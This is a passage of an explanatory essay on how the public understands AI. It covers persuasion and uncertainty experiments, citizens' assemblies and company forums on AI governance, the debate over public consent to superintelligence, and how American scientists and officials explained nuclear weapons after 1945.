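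Published tests of how consensus messages or false balance affect people's views of AI are hard to find. The climate results suggest that people would be more likely to remember that experts agree than to believe the claim itself. People might be easier to persuade about next-word prediction than about climate change, because few people's political identity depends on how chatbots generate text.

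### Admitting uncertainty

Experts sometimes fear that they will lose the public's trust if they admit how little they know. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some people saw a single figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration. Others saw the figure with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

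People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. An explainer who reports one of METR's time horizons can therefore include its margin of error without much fear of losing her audience. The better reason to include it is that the figure alone would mislead them.

These results may not apply to all uncertainty about AI. A statistics office can usually calculate a range from the errors in its past estimates. When two scientists disagree about whether AI could escape human control, no sample or formula produces a range, so an explainer can only describe the disagreement. Listeners may react to that differently than to a margin of error, for example by concluding that nobody knows anything.

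### People who think they understand

People are unlikely to look for an explanation if they believe they already have one. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write step-by-step accounts of how some of them worked and rate themselves again. Their ratings fell because writing the accounts showed them what they could not explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as the names of capital cities.

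Many chatbot users probably have this illusion, since daily users in the Rutgers survey were much more confident than their quiz scores justified. A teacher could ask them to write down what happens between pressing enter and seeing the reply. Many would get stuck after the first sentence, which might make them more interested in hearing the rest.

People who notice their own ignorance don't necessarily change their opinions. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that Americans became more moderate about policies after trying to explain how those policies would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) repeated the experiments with about 1,050 people in total. Participants again admitted that they understood less than they had thought, but their views stayed as extreme as before.

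In *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least but Think They Know the Most* (2019), Fernbach and other colleagues found that the Americans most strongly opposed to genetically modified food scored lowest on a quiz about science and genetics but rated their own understanding highest. They found a similar pattern in surveys in France and Germany, but not in opinions about climate change.

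This work is correlational. Strong opponents may have felt informed because they had read a lot about farming or corporate power, which the quiz did not cover. It would also be wrong to assume the same pattern holds for AI, where strong views go in both directions. People certain that AI will destroy humanity or that it is all hype may be overconfident, and a researcher would need to test both groups.

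### Months later, among other messages, and from a distrusted source

Most of these experiments measured people's answers within an hour of the explanation. Some changes of mind do last. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their reasons with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But the chatbot answered each person's own arguments, which a leaflet or headline can't do.

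A lasting effect is not always desirable in lessons about AI, because a lesson about what AI agents can't do may be out of date within months. Lessons about how language models produce text should stay accurate longer.

Experiments also often test a message without the competing messages people see elsewhere. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden and colleagues found that telling Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised their estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. When people also read a misleading petition that denied the agreement, most of the gain disappeared. People who read an explanation of AI will also see company advertising, films and warnings from campaigners, so an experiment that tests the explanation alone can't show how much of its effect will last.

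People's reactions to the source of a message are also hard to reproduce in an experiment. Participants in a paid study have agreed to read what the researchers give them, whereas outside the laboratory many would stop reading when they saw the name of a company or politician they distrust. Researchers could attribute the same text to OpenAI, a university and a government agency and compare the results, but this would measure the effect of the name only on people who had to read the text. A short experiment also can't create distrust like that of the farmers in Wynne's study, who had distrusted the nuclear industry for almost thirty years when the scientists came to explain the isotopes.

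## Trials of public participation in decisions about AI

The people in these experiments read what the researchers gave them and had no influence on what happened next. A mini-public is a small group of citizens, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and recommend what a government or company should do. Its members have days instead of minutes to consider an issue, and they can question the people who explain AI to them. Companies, governments and universities have held mini-publics on AI since 2023, mostly on narrower questions than whether anyone should build the most powerful systems.

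### From the lottery to the recommendations

Organisers usually start by inviting thousands of randomly chosen people. Most never reply, so the organisers draw a second random sample from those who accept, adjusting it until the panel matches the population in age, sex, education and region. In *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, describes members meeting for a few weekends, or sometimes for months, with pay, coverage of childcare costs and help from facilitators. She would like such panels to replace elected politicians.

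Panel members hear speakers with different views, question them, and talk in small groups, where a facilitator keeps the most vocal members from dominating. They then draft recommendations, amend them, vote, and give a report to whoever convened the panel. People often call the larger and longer versions citizens' assemblies.

James Fishkin of Stanford developed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s, according to Democracy Technologies. A random sample of people fills in a questionnaire, spends a weekend with balanced briefing papers, small groups and expert panels, and then fills in the same questionnaire again. The main result is the change between the two sets of answers, and participants don't have to agree on a text. A control group answers the questionnaire both times but skips the weekend.

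Many mini-publics have about 60 members, which is a small sample for measuring opinion. Most deliberative polls use a few hundred. If a share *p* of the population holds a view and the organisers draw *n* people, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an evenly split question and 60 people, that is 1.96 × √(0.25/60), or about 13 percentage points. The sample may also miss a small minority. If one citizen in twenty holds a view, the chance that none of the 60 people hold it is 0.95^60, or about 5%.

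All the sizes below come from real trials on AI.

| People drawn | Margin of error on an evenly split question | Chance that a view held by one in twenty is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | about 30 points | 57% |
| 40 | about 15 points | 13% |
| 60 | about 13 points | 5% |
| 150 | about 8 points | under 0.1% |
| 393 | about 5 points | close to zero |

Suppose 35 members of a 60-person panel (58%) vote to ban some use of AI. Another 60 people drawn in the same way might well have voted against the ban. A vote of 50 to 10 would be much better evidence that most citizens would agree if they spent as many weekends on the subject. That inference still assumes that people who accept the invitation to join the panel think like those who ignore it.

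A panel of 60 can help find out which arguments people still find convincing after an hour of questions, what conditions they would attach to a technology, and whether members who strongly disagree at first can write a proposal that nearly all of them accept. It is a poor way to measure how many people want something.

### What the companies asked

Meta has run the largest trials. In 2022 it held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail its second forum, held in October 2023 on AI chatbots. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a deliberative poll on 38 proposals. They discussed, for example, whether a chatbot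 should tell users it is a bot, and whether people should be allowed to use one for a romantic relationship.

Each proposal came with background material and arguments on both sides, which an advisory committee had checked. Software moderated the video discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had not spoken and intervening when somebody was rude. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with differing views.

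Participants left with a slightly better opinion of AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. In both countries, agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points. A group can evidently come to like a technology more while learning about one of its faults. In general, the views of participants who had used chatbots and those who had not used them moved closer together.

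Chang and colleagues overstate how representative the participants were when they call them highly representative. The polling firm interviewed about 16,300 members of its volunteer panels. A third of them were interested, and about 9% of those interviewed took part to the end. These participants were probably unusually keen, like the public sample of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and weighting can't correct for that. The control group doesn't fully solve the problem either. Among the interested people, 74% of those assigned to the control group answered the second survey, compared with 39% of those invited to the discussions, so the control group probably includes many people who would have skipped the weekend.

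A third forum, in October 2024, had about 900 participants in five countries (Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*). They discussed how far AI agents should personalise their help and act without being asked (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*).

In November 2025 the same laboratory ran a forum for six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising anything. The discussions also showed that people needed to understand agents better. This fits the Pew survey, in which hardly any Americans thought of agents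 when asked about AI.

In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) said that Meta was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit. However, it is hard to find a public account of which of the 38 proposals Meta adopted, and which it rejected and why.

Anthropic went further in one respect by using public votes to change how a model behaved, which is rare. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to write a "constitution" for a language model, which is a list of principles that developers train the model to follow. About 1,000 Americans proposed short statements online and voted on one another's, and Anthropic trained a model on the ones with broad support. Landemore reports that in some areas this model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the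 company's own list.

Unlike members of a mini-public, participants heard no evidence and questioned no experts, so the exercise collected the opinions they already had. It also had little lasting effect. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, written by a small internal team with comments from a few outside experts and from the model.

In 2023 OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each a grant to build a prototype for collecting public input on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported. Her judgement is a little harsh, because in 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave, and said it had changed some of its rules as a result.

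### Panels outside the companies

The smallest of these trials accompanied the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted in November 2023. Connected by Data, a campaign group, recruited 11 people by lot for a People's Panel on AI. They spent several days at public events around the summit and wrote seven recommendations, including one for a global AI body with citizen members. A panel of 11 would probably include nobody who held a view shared by only one citizen in twenty. The government had not commissioned the panel and did not have to respond to its recommendations.

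Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen citizens while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. They met over three weekends between February and April 2024 to say what they wanted from European policy on AI. By then negotiators had settled the text of the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March, so the citizens could no longer change the law itself, though they could still influence how officials applied it.

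Taiwan's trial has the best claim to have led to a law. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected about 450 volunteers from those who responded. They discussed in small online groups what to do about fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. That July the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. The government had already wanted to act against fraud, so a similar law might have passed without the trial. Commentators disagree about Taiwan's wider experiments with digital democracy. RAND's *Enhancing Democracy with AI*, a reading list, includes both an admiring article and one that calls them "a huge flop".

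Universities have organised several of the newer trials. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports 20 proposals from 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland, who met in November 2025. The organisers also surveyed 734 residents. The combination is sensible because the survey can show how common an opinion is, while the assembly can show what people conclude after discussing it.

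A month earlier, the Stanford laboratory held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law with 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, plus a control group for each (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The law covers software that helps make decisions such as who gets a job or a home, and the discussion did not cover chatbots and other generative systems.

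Members of the public also gave their views on AI in two other ways in autumn 2026. About 150 randomly chosen Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, with AI as one of many subjects, and the Commission said these would inform its work (The Brussels Times, *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*). California let any resident comment on AI through an online programme. The themes with the most support were making companies pay for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how people can use AI safely (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026)). One participant wanted companies to "open up their black box". An open invitation reaches more people than random selection but attracts those who already care about the subject,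 so the ranking shows the priorities of Californians who were motivated to take part.

### When nobody has to decide anything

Most of these reports went to recipients who were free to ignore them. In testimony to Congress in December 2025, Noveck called the general pattern "conversation without consequences". She thinks participation is more likely to have no effect than to go badly wrong, and that people who give their time and hear nothing back become more cynical.

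Her starkest example is Madrid's online platform. In seven years, more than 460,000 residents opened accounts and made over 28,000 proposals, of which the city enacted one. A proposal needed the support of 1% of the population and could then wait more than a year for a final decision. Singapore tried mini-publics of 50 people and abandoned them after a handful.

Even a government that wants to listen can receive more replies than it can handle. Noveck cites a British estimate that 30,000 replies to a public consultation occupy 25 analysts for three months. She recommends that institutions ask specific questions (such as which clause of a bill would affect your town, and how), use AI to sort the replies, and publish a short account of what they accepted or rejected. Brazil's Senate comes close to this. In 2024 citizens sent 69,000 questions for 440 committee hearings, and senators responded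 to about 90% of them. Noveck has a professional interest in such tools because she helps governments build and use them, but her examples include many failures.

*Lost in Translation* (2025) similarly argues that policymakers ask for citizens' comments on AI without really listening to them. It also suggests that AI tools might help officials make sense of the comments. However, people who are worried about AI companies may dislike having one of those companies' products summarise their complaints.

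### Nobody has put the pace of frontier AI to a panel

None of these trials seems to have asked citizens chosen by lot how fast companies should develop frontier AI, or whether anyone should build superintelligence. The closest examples involved people who had chosen to take part. The audience at the Harvard book talk in March 2026 heard a long argument about extinction, and Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* records activists discussing superintelligence among themselves. One activist remarked that even the most knowledgeable people who want to stop superintelligence "cannot suggest any feasible decision".

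In August 2025 the Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefed a national sample of Americans on the benefits of AI and on fears that it might help bad actors take down energy grids or seize control of weapons, and then surveyed them. Because the survey was a questionnaire, respondents couldn't question an expert or hear what other people thought.

According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, this British parliamentary committee proposed prohibiting the development of very powerful AI systems and consulting the public on the details. The decision to prohibit them would be made before the consultation.

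Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, make the most ambitious proposal, a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity and be independent of governments and AI companies. Their essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), compares the race between the United States and China to a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat for days. If one leaves to chase a hare, he gets a small but certain meal and the others go hungry.

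An example with made-up numbers shows why trust matters in this game. If a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the other country does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing, then a country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q* can expect 10*q* from slowing down. It should therefore slow down only if *q* is above 60%. Landemore and Tang want to raise *q* through inspections and a witness that both sides believe. They argue that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and judge by the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government.

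The argument depends on the payoffs assigned to each outcome. If one government values racing while its rival slows down at 12, it will race even when it trusts the rival completely, and an assembly can't change that by vouching for anyone. Members of an assembly would also have to rely on inspectors to learn what was happening in a data centre. Their approval might make an inspection more believable to the public, but it is less clear why it would reassure an intelligence agency.

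### What makes this subject hard for a panel

A city planning a tram line can draw a panel from the people who will ride the tram or live beside it. A technology that might kill everyone affects all countries equally, but a world assembly of 100 randomly chosen people would include a Belgian only about one time in seven. Meta's 32-country forum shows that companies can organise discussions on that scale online, though its subject was harassment. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent global assembly that was then being set up, with climate change as its first subject.

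People not yet born can't take part, although human extinction would prevent them from ever living. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, some residents discussed local plans as if they were living in 2060, and they gave more weight to long-term projects than did residents who spoke for themselves. No trial on AI appears to have used this method. Participants would have to guess what future people want, and both sides of the AI debate claim to speak for them.

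Another difficulty is that those who consult the public may have little power to act on the answers. A local council can usually act on whether residents will accept a nuclear waste site, but it can do almost nothing with their views on frontier AI, because a few companies decide what to build. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution partly tested a remedy, since the company consulting the public also trained the model. But participants could influence only how the model behaved, not whether or when Anthropic built a stronger one.

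Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests an untried way to give citizens some power over AI companies without a general law. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would receive three months of instruction, then serve for two years and select three model constitutions. To get certain federal contracts, a company would have to train its model on one of them. Companies could refuse, but most would probably want the contracts. Experts in government and industry would compile the council's instructional materials, so the companies would help instruct the people choosing their rules.

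Much of the best evidence is also secret. If METR could not publish most of what it found informative at Anthropic, a panel of citizens would presumably see even less. Organisers could swear a few members to secrecy and let them question the evaluators, much as courts sometimes hear evidence in private, though none of the trials above seems to have done so. Like METR, those members could tell the public what they had concluded but not why.

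Panels are slow as well. Meta's chatbot forum met in October 2023, and the analysis appeared the following April. Recent figures suggest that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow nearly sixfold over the course of a panel that takes nine months from the first invitation to the report. The evidence that members heard in the first month could be badly out of date by the time the report comes out.

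Faster methods exist. In one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope for from it. This tested how quickly people can be consulted, but not deliberation, and it left out everyone who doesn't use Claude. Landemore proposes a consultation through chatbots within months, then live online discussions, and finally assemblies in every country, with each stage able to overrule the one before. A chatbot that summarised humanity's views could distort them, and she cites an investigation by The Economist which found that models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in 88 countries.

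I think Xiyue (2026) gives a better answer in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. An assembly can set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and judge afterwards whether they kept to them, but it should not try to manage the emergency itself. For instance, it could decide that the government may shut down a data centre for 48 hours without asking anyone but must go to parliament for a longer shutdown. Such a rule doesn't go out of date when a new model appears.

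Small chances of enormous harm are hard for anyone to think about. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and a one-in-20 chance amounts to 400 million, but a listener may find both just frightening and unlikely. Doctors have had some success explaining risks as numbers of people out of 1,000, which works when somebody has counted patients. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction from AI that way, and experts' estimates run from practically zero to well over one in ten. No AI panel seems to have tested a way to explain such a range.

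Finally, the people who choose the speakers can influence the result. The senators at Bernie Sanders's briefing heard only from speakers who were alarmed about AI, and a panel that heard only from company staff might be reassured. The trials have tested partial remedies. Outside organisations checked the briefing papers for the 2025 forum on agents, and some of them also supplied speakers. Danish panels on new technologies have helped to choose their own experts since the 1980s. Neither method shows how much the choice of speakers matters. To measure that, an organiser would have to assign citizens at random to two panels with different speakers and compare the results, which would double the cost. A conclusion that both panels reached would be much harder to dismiss.

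### Whether the public should have to consent

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the development will be safe and controllable. Many well-known scientists signed it, including Hinton and Bengio.

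The second condition has both a moral and a practical justification. Morally, a mountaineer may accept a one-in-20 chance of dying but may not impose that risk on her neighbours for her own enjoyment. By the same reasoning, if company researchers think their work carries a risk of killing everyone, they need other people's agreement, however good the benefits might be. On the practical side, the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* argues that without public participation, both the spread of AI and the rules for it will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash.

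Supporters of the statement can ask for a fair procedure without demanding that everyone agree. Opponents can rightly point out that no society works by universal consent. Governments build roads knowing that people will die on them, and they don't ask each pedestrian. But roads do have a fair procedure, since voters can at least remove the minister.

Buy-in is harder to define. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a poll in which 64% of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for restrictions, and its question mentioned safety but no drawbacks. In the CBS News poll a year later, most Americans wanted to stay ahead of China. It is also unclear whether 51% in one country would be enough, since Americans could consent while most Indians refuse, and an American company's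 superintelligence would endanger both.

The condition is also lopsided because it requires public agreement to build superintelligence but not to impose the ban. The usual defence is that a ban can be lifted but extinction can't be reversed. I find that persuasive for a ban of a few years, but less so the longer the ban lasts, because people who die of a disease that AI might have helped to cure can't be brought back either.

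### Citizens, experts or elected politicians

The first argument for leaving the decision to experts is that they know more. If only about a quarter of Americans can pick out how a chatbot produces an answer, it seems rash to let a randomly selected group of them make decisions about superintelligence. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues for more public input because people distrust both the federal government and technology executives. But he also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either, which might equally be a reason to let experts decide.

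Supporters of mini-publics reply that members learn, and that the central question is not technical. Xiyue proposes that assemblies say what a society values and how much risk it will accept in pursuit of those values. On this view, engineers would estimate the chance that a model escapes control, and citizens would say how high a chance they would tolerate.

This division of labour works well when the engineers roughly agree. Suppose that citizens set the limit at one in 1,000. If the engineers' estimates run from one in 10,000 to one in five, the model passes on some estimates and fails on others, so whoever picks the estimate decides the outcome. The panel could instead say who should bear the burden of proof, for example by allowing a model only if several independent teams have failed to make it break out. Citizens are as entitled as anyone to choose such a rule, and they can do so without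 settling the engineers' disagreement.

Others would leave the decision to elected politicians, whom voters can remove. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a hostile review of Landemore's latest book, says that her plan would rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". Citizens who aren't picked in the lottery can't vote for the assembly's members or punish them for a bad decision. Landemore replies that elections favour the rich, the well connected and the arrogant, and that elected politicians mostly respond to the wealthy and educated. Assembly members would at least have no campaigns to finance. But even if she is right about elections, it doesn't follow that 100 people who answer to nobody would do better than politicians when large companies have billions of dollars at stake.

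In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) value assemblies for another reason, which is that taking part trains people to weigh evidence and disagree productively. The benefit is probably real, but at present it reaches very few people. If a country of 60 million convened 60 new people every month, it would need more than 80,000 years to include everyone.

In Ireland, a citizens' assembly heard experts on abortion and recommended changing the constitution, a parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Two-thirds voted for it, much the same share as in the assembly. One Project's *How to Make AI* cites Ireland in arguing that assemblies should have authority to set binding goals and limits for AI, but the Irish assembly only advised, and voters made the decision. The process also took well over a year, on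 a subject that most adults already understood. A citizen board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave an answer on gene research in months, but the council there had the power to decide what research could take place in the city.

### The charge against company exercises

Critics say that a company can use public forums to look democratic while keeping every decision for itself. Meta picked the four countries for its chatbot forum and paid for the event. Participants could discuss whether a chatbot should flirt, but the agenda did not include whether Meta should slow down. Praise for the forums can also come from the people who ran them. The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped run the forums, found them feasible and informed, and said that they produced concrete recommendations.

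The organisers have a partial defence. The Stanford team published the results whether or not they suited Meta, including cases where participants' opinions did not change. A company that releases such findings gives its critics something to quote if it later goes against what participants said. No law obliges companies to consult anyone, so if people refused to take part on principle, companies would have only their own opinions to go on.

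These trials would carry more weight if a company had publicly changed an expensive plan because a panel objected, but I know of no such case. The changes that can be traced to public input are to how a chatbot behaves. They cost a company little and may even please customers.

A company or government could answer the charge by promising, before a panel meets, to carry out its recommendations or explain each refusal. Critics could then check whether it kept its word. But even a strong promise may be broken. In 2019 President Macron told the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or direct regulation. He later rejected some, and his government weakened many of the others. French citizens could hold that against him at the next election, but Meta's users have no comparable vote.

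## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power: how an earlier danger was explained

Long before frontier AI, scientists and governments had to explain nuclear weapons, and later nuclear power, to a public that found the technology hard to understand. Both were partly secret and could kill enormous numbers of people. Historians have since read many of the once-secret documents, and pollsters questioned the public at the time, so we know fairly well what people learned and what effect it had. Most of this evidence is American.

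### The scientists' campaign after Hiroshima

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August 1945, and on 12 August it published an account of how it had made them. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had written to the Secretary of War a year earlier that the country would have to give the public the essential scientific facts once it used such a weapon. In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the physicist Henry Smyth conceded that one could not expect the average citizen to understand how the bomb worked. He wrote for engineers and scientists, who would explain it to everyone else.

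The report sold well over 100,000 copies, but it left out most of the chemistry and engineering, which the army kept secret. Smyth could describe much of the physics because it was already in pre-war journals. The historian Rebecca Schwartz has argued that this emphasis on physics is partly why people came to think of the bomb as the physicists' achievement, although most of the work was industrial.

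Many of the people who built the bomb did start explaining it, but they also wanted to change policy. In October 1945 President Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a commission sweeping powers over atomic research and allowed military officers to help run it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, found the bill acceptable, but many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge did not, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They lobbied Congress and in November founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. According to its own *Our History*, the federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948.

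In December 1945 scientists in Chicago started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *One World or None*, a one-dollar book of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, followed in March 1946 and sold about 100,000 copies. In one essay Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, imagined the same kind of bomb falling on New York. The chemist Harold Urey told magazine readers that he was a frightened man and was writing to frighten them.

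The scientists won civilian control of atomic energy. Truman dropped the May-Johnson bill before the end of November, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill on 20 December, according to the American Physical Society. But Congress, alarmed by news of Soviet spying, tightened the rival bill's secrecy provisions before Truman signed it the following August.

The scientists lost the fight for international control, but it produced their most successful teaching. In January 1946 a State Department committee appointed five consultants to draft a plan. They included Oppenheimer, the head of a public electricity company, and executives from the telephone and chemical industries, according to the Nuclear Museum. Oppenheimer began by teaching the others nuclear physics. As the consultants recount in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they then visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, questioned scientists,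 and spent more than seven weeks on almost nothing but this work.

The consultants learned that a country could use much of the same material and equipment for electricity and for bombs, and concluded that inspectors alone could not stop it from cheating. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Within two months, a few able people who had known almost no physics had worked out a detailed policy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, scoffed that David Lilienthal, the chairman, would ask Oppenheimer which tie to wear. Oppenheimer's pupils had reached conclusions close to his own views, and it is hard to know whether a different physicist would have led them to different ones.

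In June 1946, Bernard Baruch took a revised plan to the United Nations that included punishments no country could veto. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, would not agree. A better-informed American public would probably not have changed that.

### What Americans knew in 1946

Eberhart (1947) reported on two national surveys taken in June and August 1946, before and after the navy's atomic bomb tests at Bikini. By August, 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, and almost all of them knew that it was enormously destructive. But a third could not say what the United Nations was for, even in terms as general as "to work for peace". Among people who said they had voted in 1944, a fifth could not.

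Those who did know of the organisation overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb, mostly because they thought this would give the secret to foreigners. Many of the same people had just told the interviewer that other countries would soon have a bomb anyway. They had learned the scientists' forecast but had not connected it to the decision it was supposed to inform.

Half of the respondents were not worried at all, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Only one in seven of the unworried gave a reason for thinking the bomb was not a danger, such as that America alone had it. Most said that worrying was useless or that the government would deal with it. One respondent, who accepted that the bomb could destroy whole cities, added, "I let the government worry about it." This is close to what Downs's theory of rational ignorance predicts. People had learned of the bomb's destructive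 power, which nobody could miss, but saw no personal use in following a debate they could not affect.

The scientists' books reached few of these people directly. Fewer than 1% of respondents said they got most of their information about the bomb from books, while very large majorities had heard about it on the radio and read about it in newspapers. In an October 1945 poll, only 2% named control of the atomic bomb as the country's most important problem for the next year, while 42% named jobs.

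The historian Paul Boyer has argued that the scientists' use of fear backfired. They hoped that frightened people would demand international control. But people could fear the bomb without knowing which policy would make them safer, and once the Soviet Union became the enemy, the same fear made them want more American bombs.

### Secrecy and Operation Candor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put civilians in charge, also made data about atomic weapons, nuclear material or nuclear energy secret from the moment they existed. Such data were "born classified", as Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014) explains. If a physicist sitting at home thought of a new way to make bomb material, her idea was a government secret before any official had seen it.

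A State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer in 1952 found that few people, even inside the government, understood how fast the nuclear stockpiles were growing, according to Hewlett and Holl's official history, *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. The panel wanted officials to tell the public how many weapons there were and how quickly the number was rising. Its members thought Americans were more likely to be complacent than hysterical. President Eisenhower was impressed, but his defence secretary, Charles Wilson, objected that the facts would frighten people.

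In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) made the argument to the public as fully as the law allowed. He compared the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. He could not mention the hydrogen bomb, which the United States had first tested in November 1952 and which was about 500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. He complained, "I must reveal its nature without revealing anything."

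Eisenhower's staff planned a publicity campaign called Operation Candor. A July 1953 memorandum proposed six fifteen-minute radio and television programmes, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's summary, *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat* (1953). By late August, the plan was for seven programmes, and the president would reveal secret information about the American and Soviet atomic positions, according to the press report *The Cabinet* (1953).

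None of the programmes went out. According to Hewlett and Holl, the speechwriter, C. D. Jackson, wrote draft after draft that ended in a gruesome account of mass death and offered no hope. Lewis Strauss, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, worked behind the scenes to prevent the release of any weapon figures. In August the Soviet Union tested a device that drew part of its power from fusion, as a hydrogen bomb does. Officials then contradicted each other in public. One said the Soviets could already deliver the most destructive weapon ever devised to targets in the United States, while Wilson thought they were three or four years behind. On 7 October Eisenhower ordered officials to clear all statements about such weapons with Strauss.

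Secrecy had confused officials as well as the public. Some of the Atomic Energy Commission's members apparently did not know the basic facts about the Soviet test, and several officials assumed the worst. Strauss said publicly that the Soviets might have beaten the United States to the hydrogen bomb, but Hewlett and Holl conclude that the device the Soviets tested was not a true hydrogen bomb.

Eisenhower found the hopeful ending he wanted in a proposal that both powers give nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use. He presented it to the United Nations on 8 December 1953 in the speech known as "Atoms for Peace". He disclosed a little, including that the American stockpile had many times the explosive force of all the munitions of the Second World War. But a plan to explain the arms race had become mainly a promise of electricity and medicine. Distillations calls it partly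 a propaganda manoeuvre. The programme led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which still inspects nuclear sites. It also trained Indian scientists who helped their country explode a bomb in 1974.

The government was no more forthcoming about fallout. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test dropped radioactive dust on Pacific islanders and a Japanese fishing crew. Almost a year later the National Security Council was still discussing what to tell the public. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Strauss saying that he had cut the references to genetic effects from the draft because "we knew very little about it". Later experiments on communicating uncertainty suggest that he could have admitted how little was known without losing much trust.

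### "The Day After" and the freeze

In the early 1980s, millions of Americans took an interest in nuclear policy. The nuclear freeze movement had a simple proposal that both superpowers stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, with inspections to verify compliance. In November 1982, voters in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on the freeze approved it. Supporters did not need to know how a warhead worked, and unlike Eberhart's respondents, they could act on their worry.

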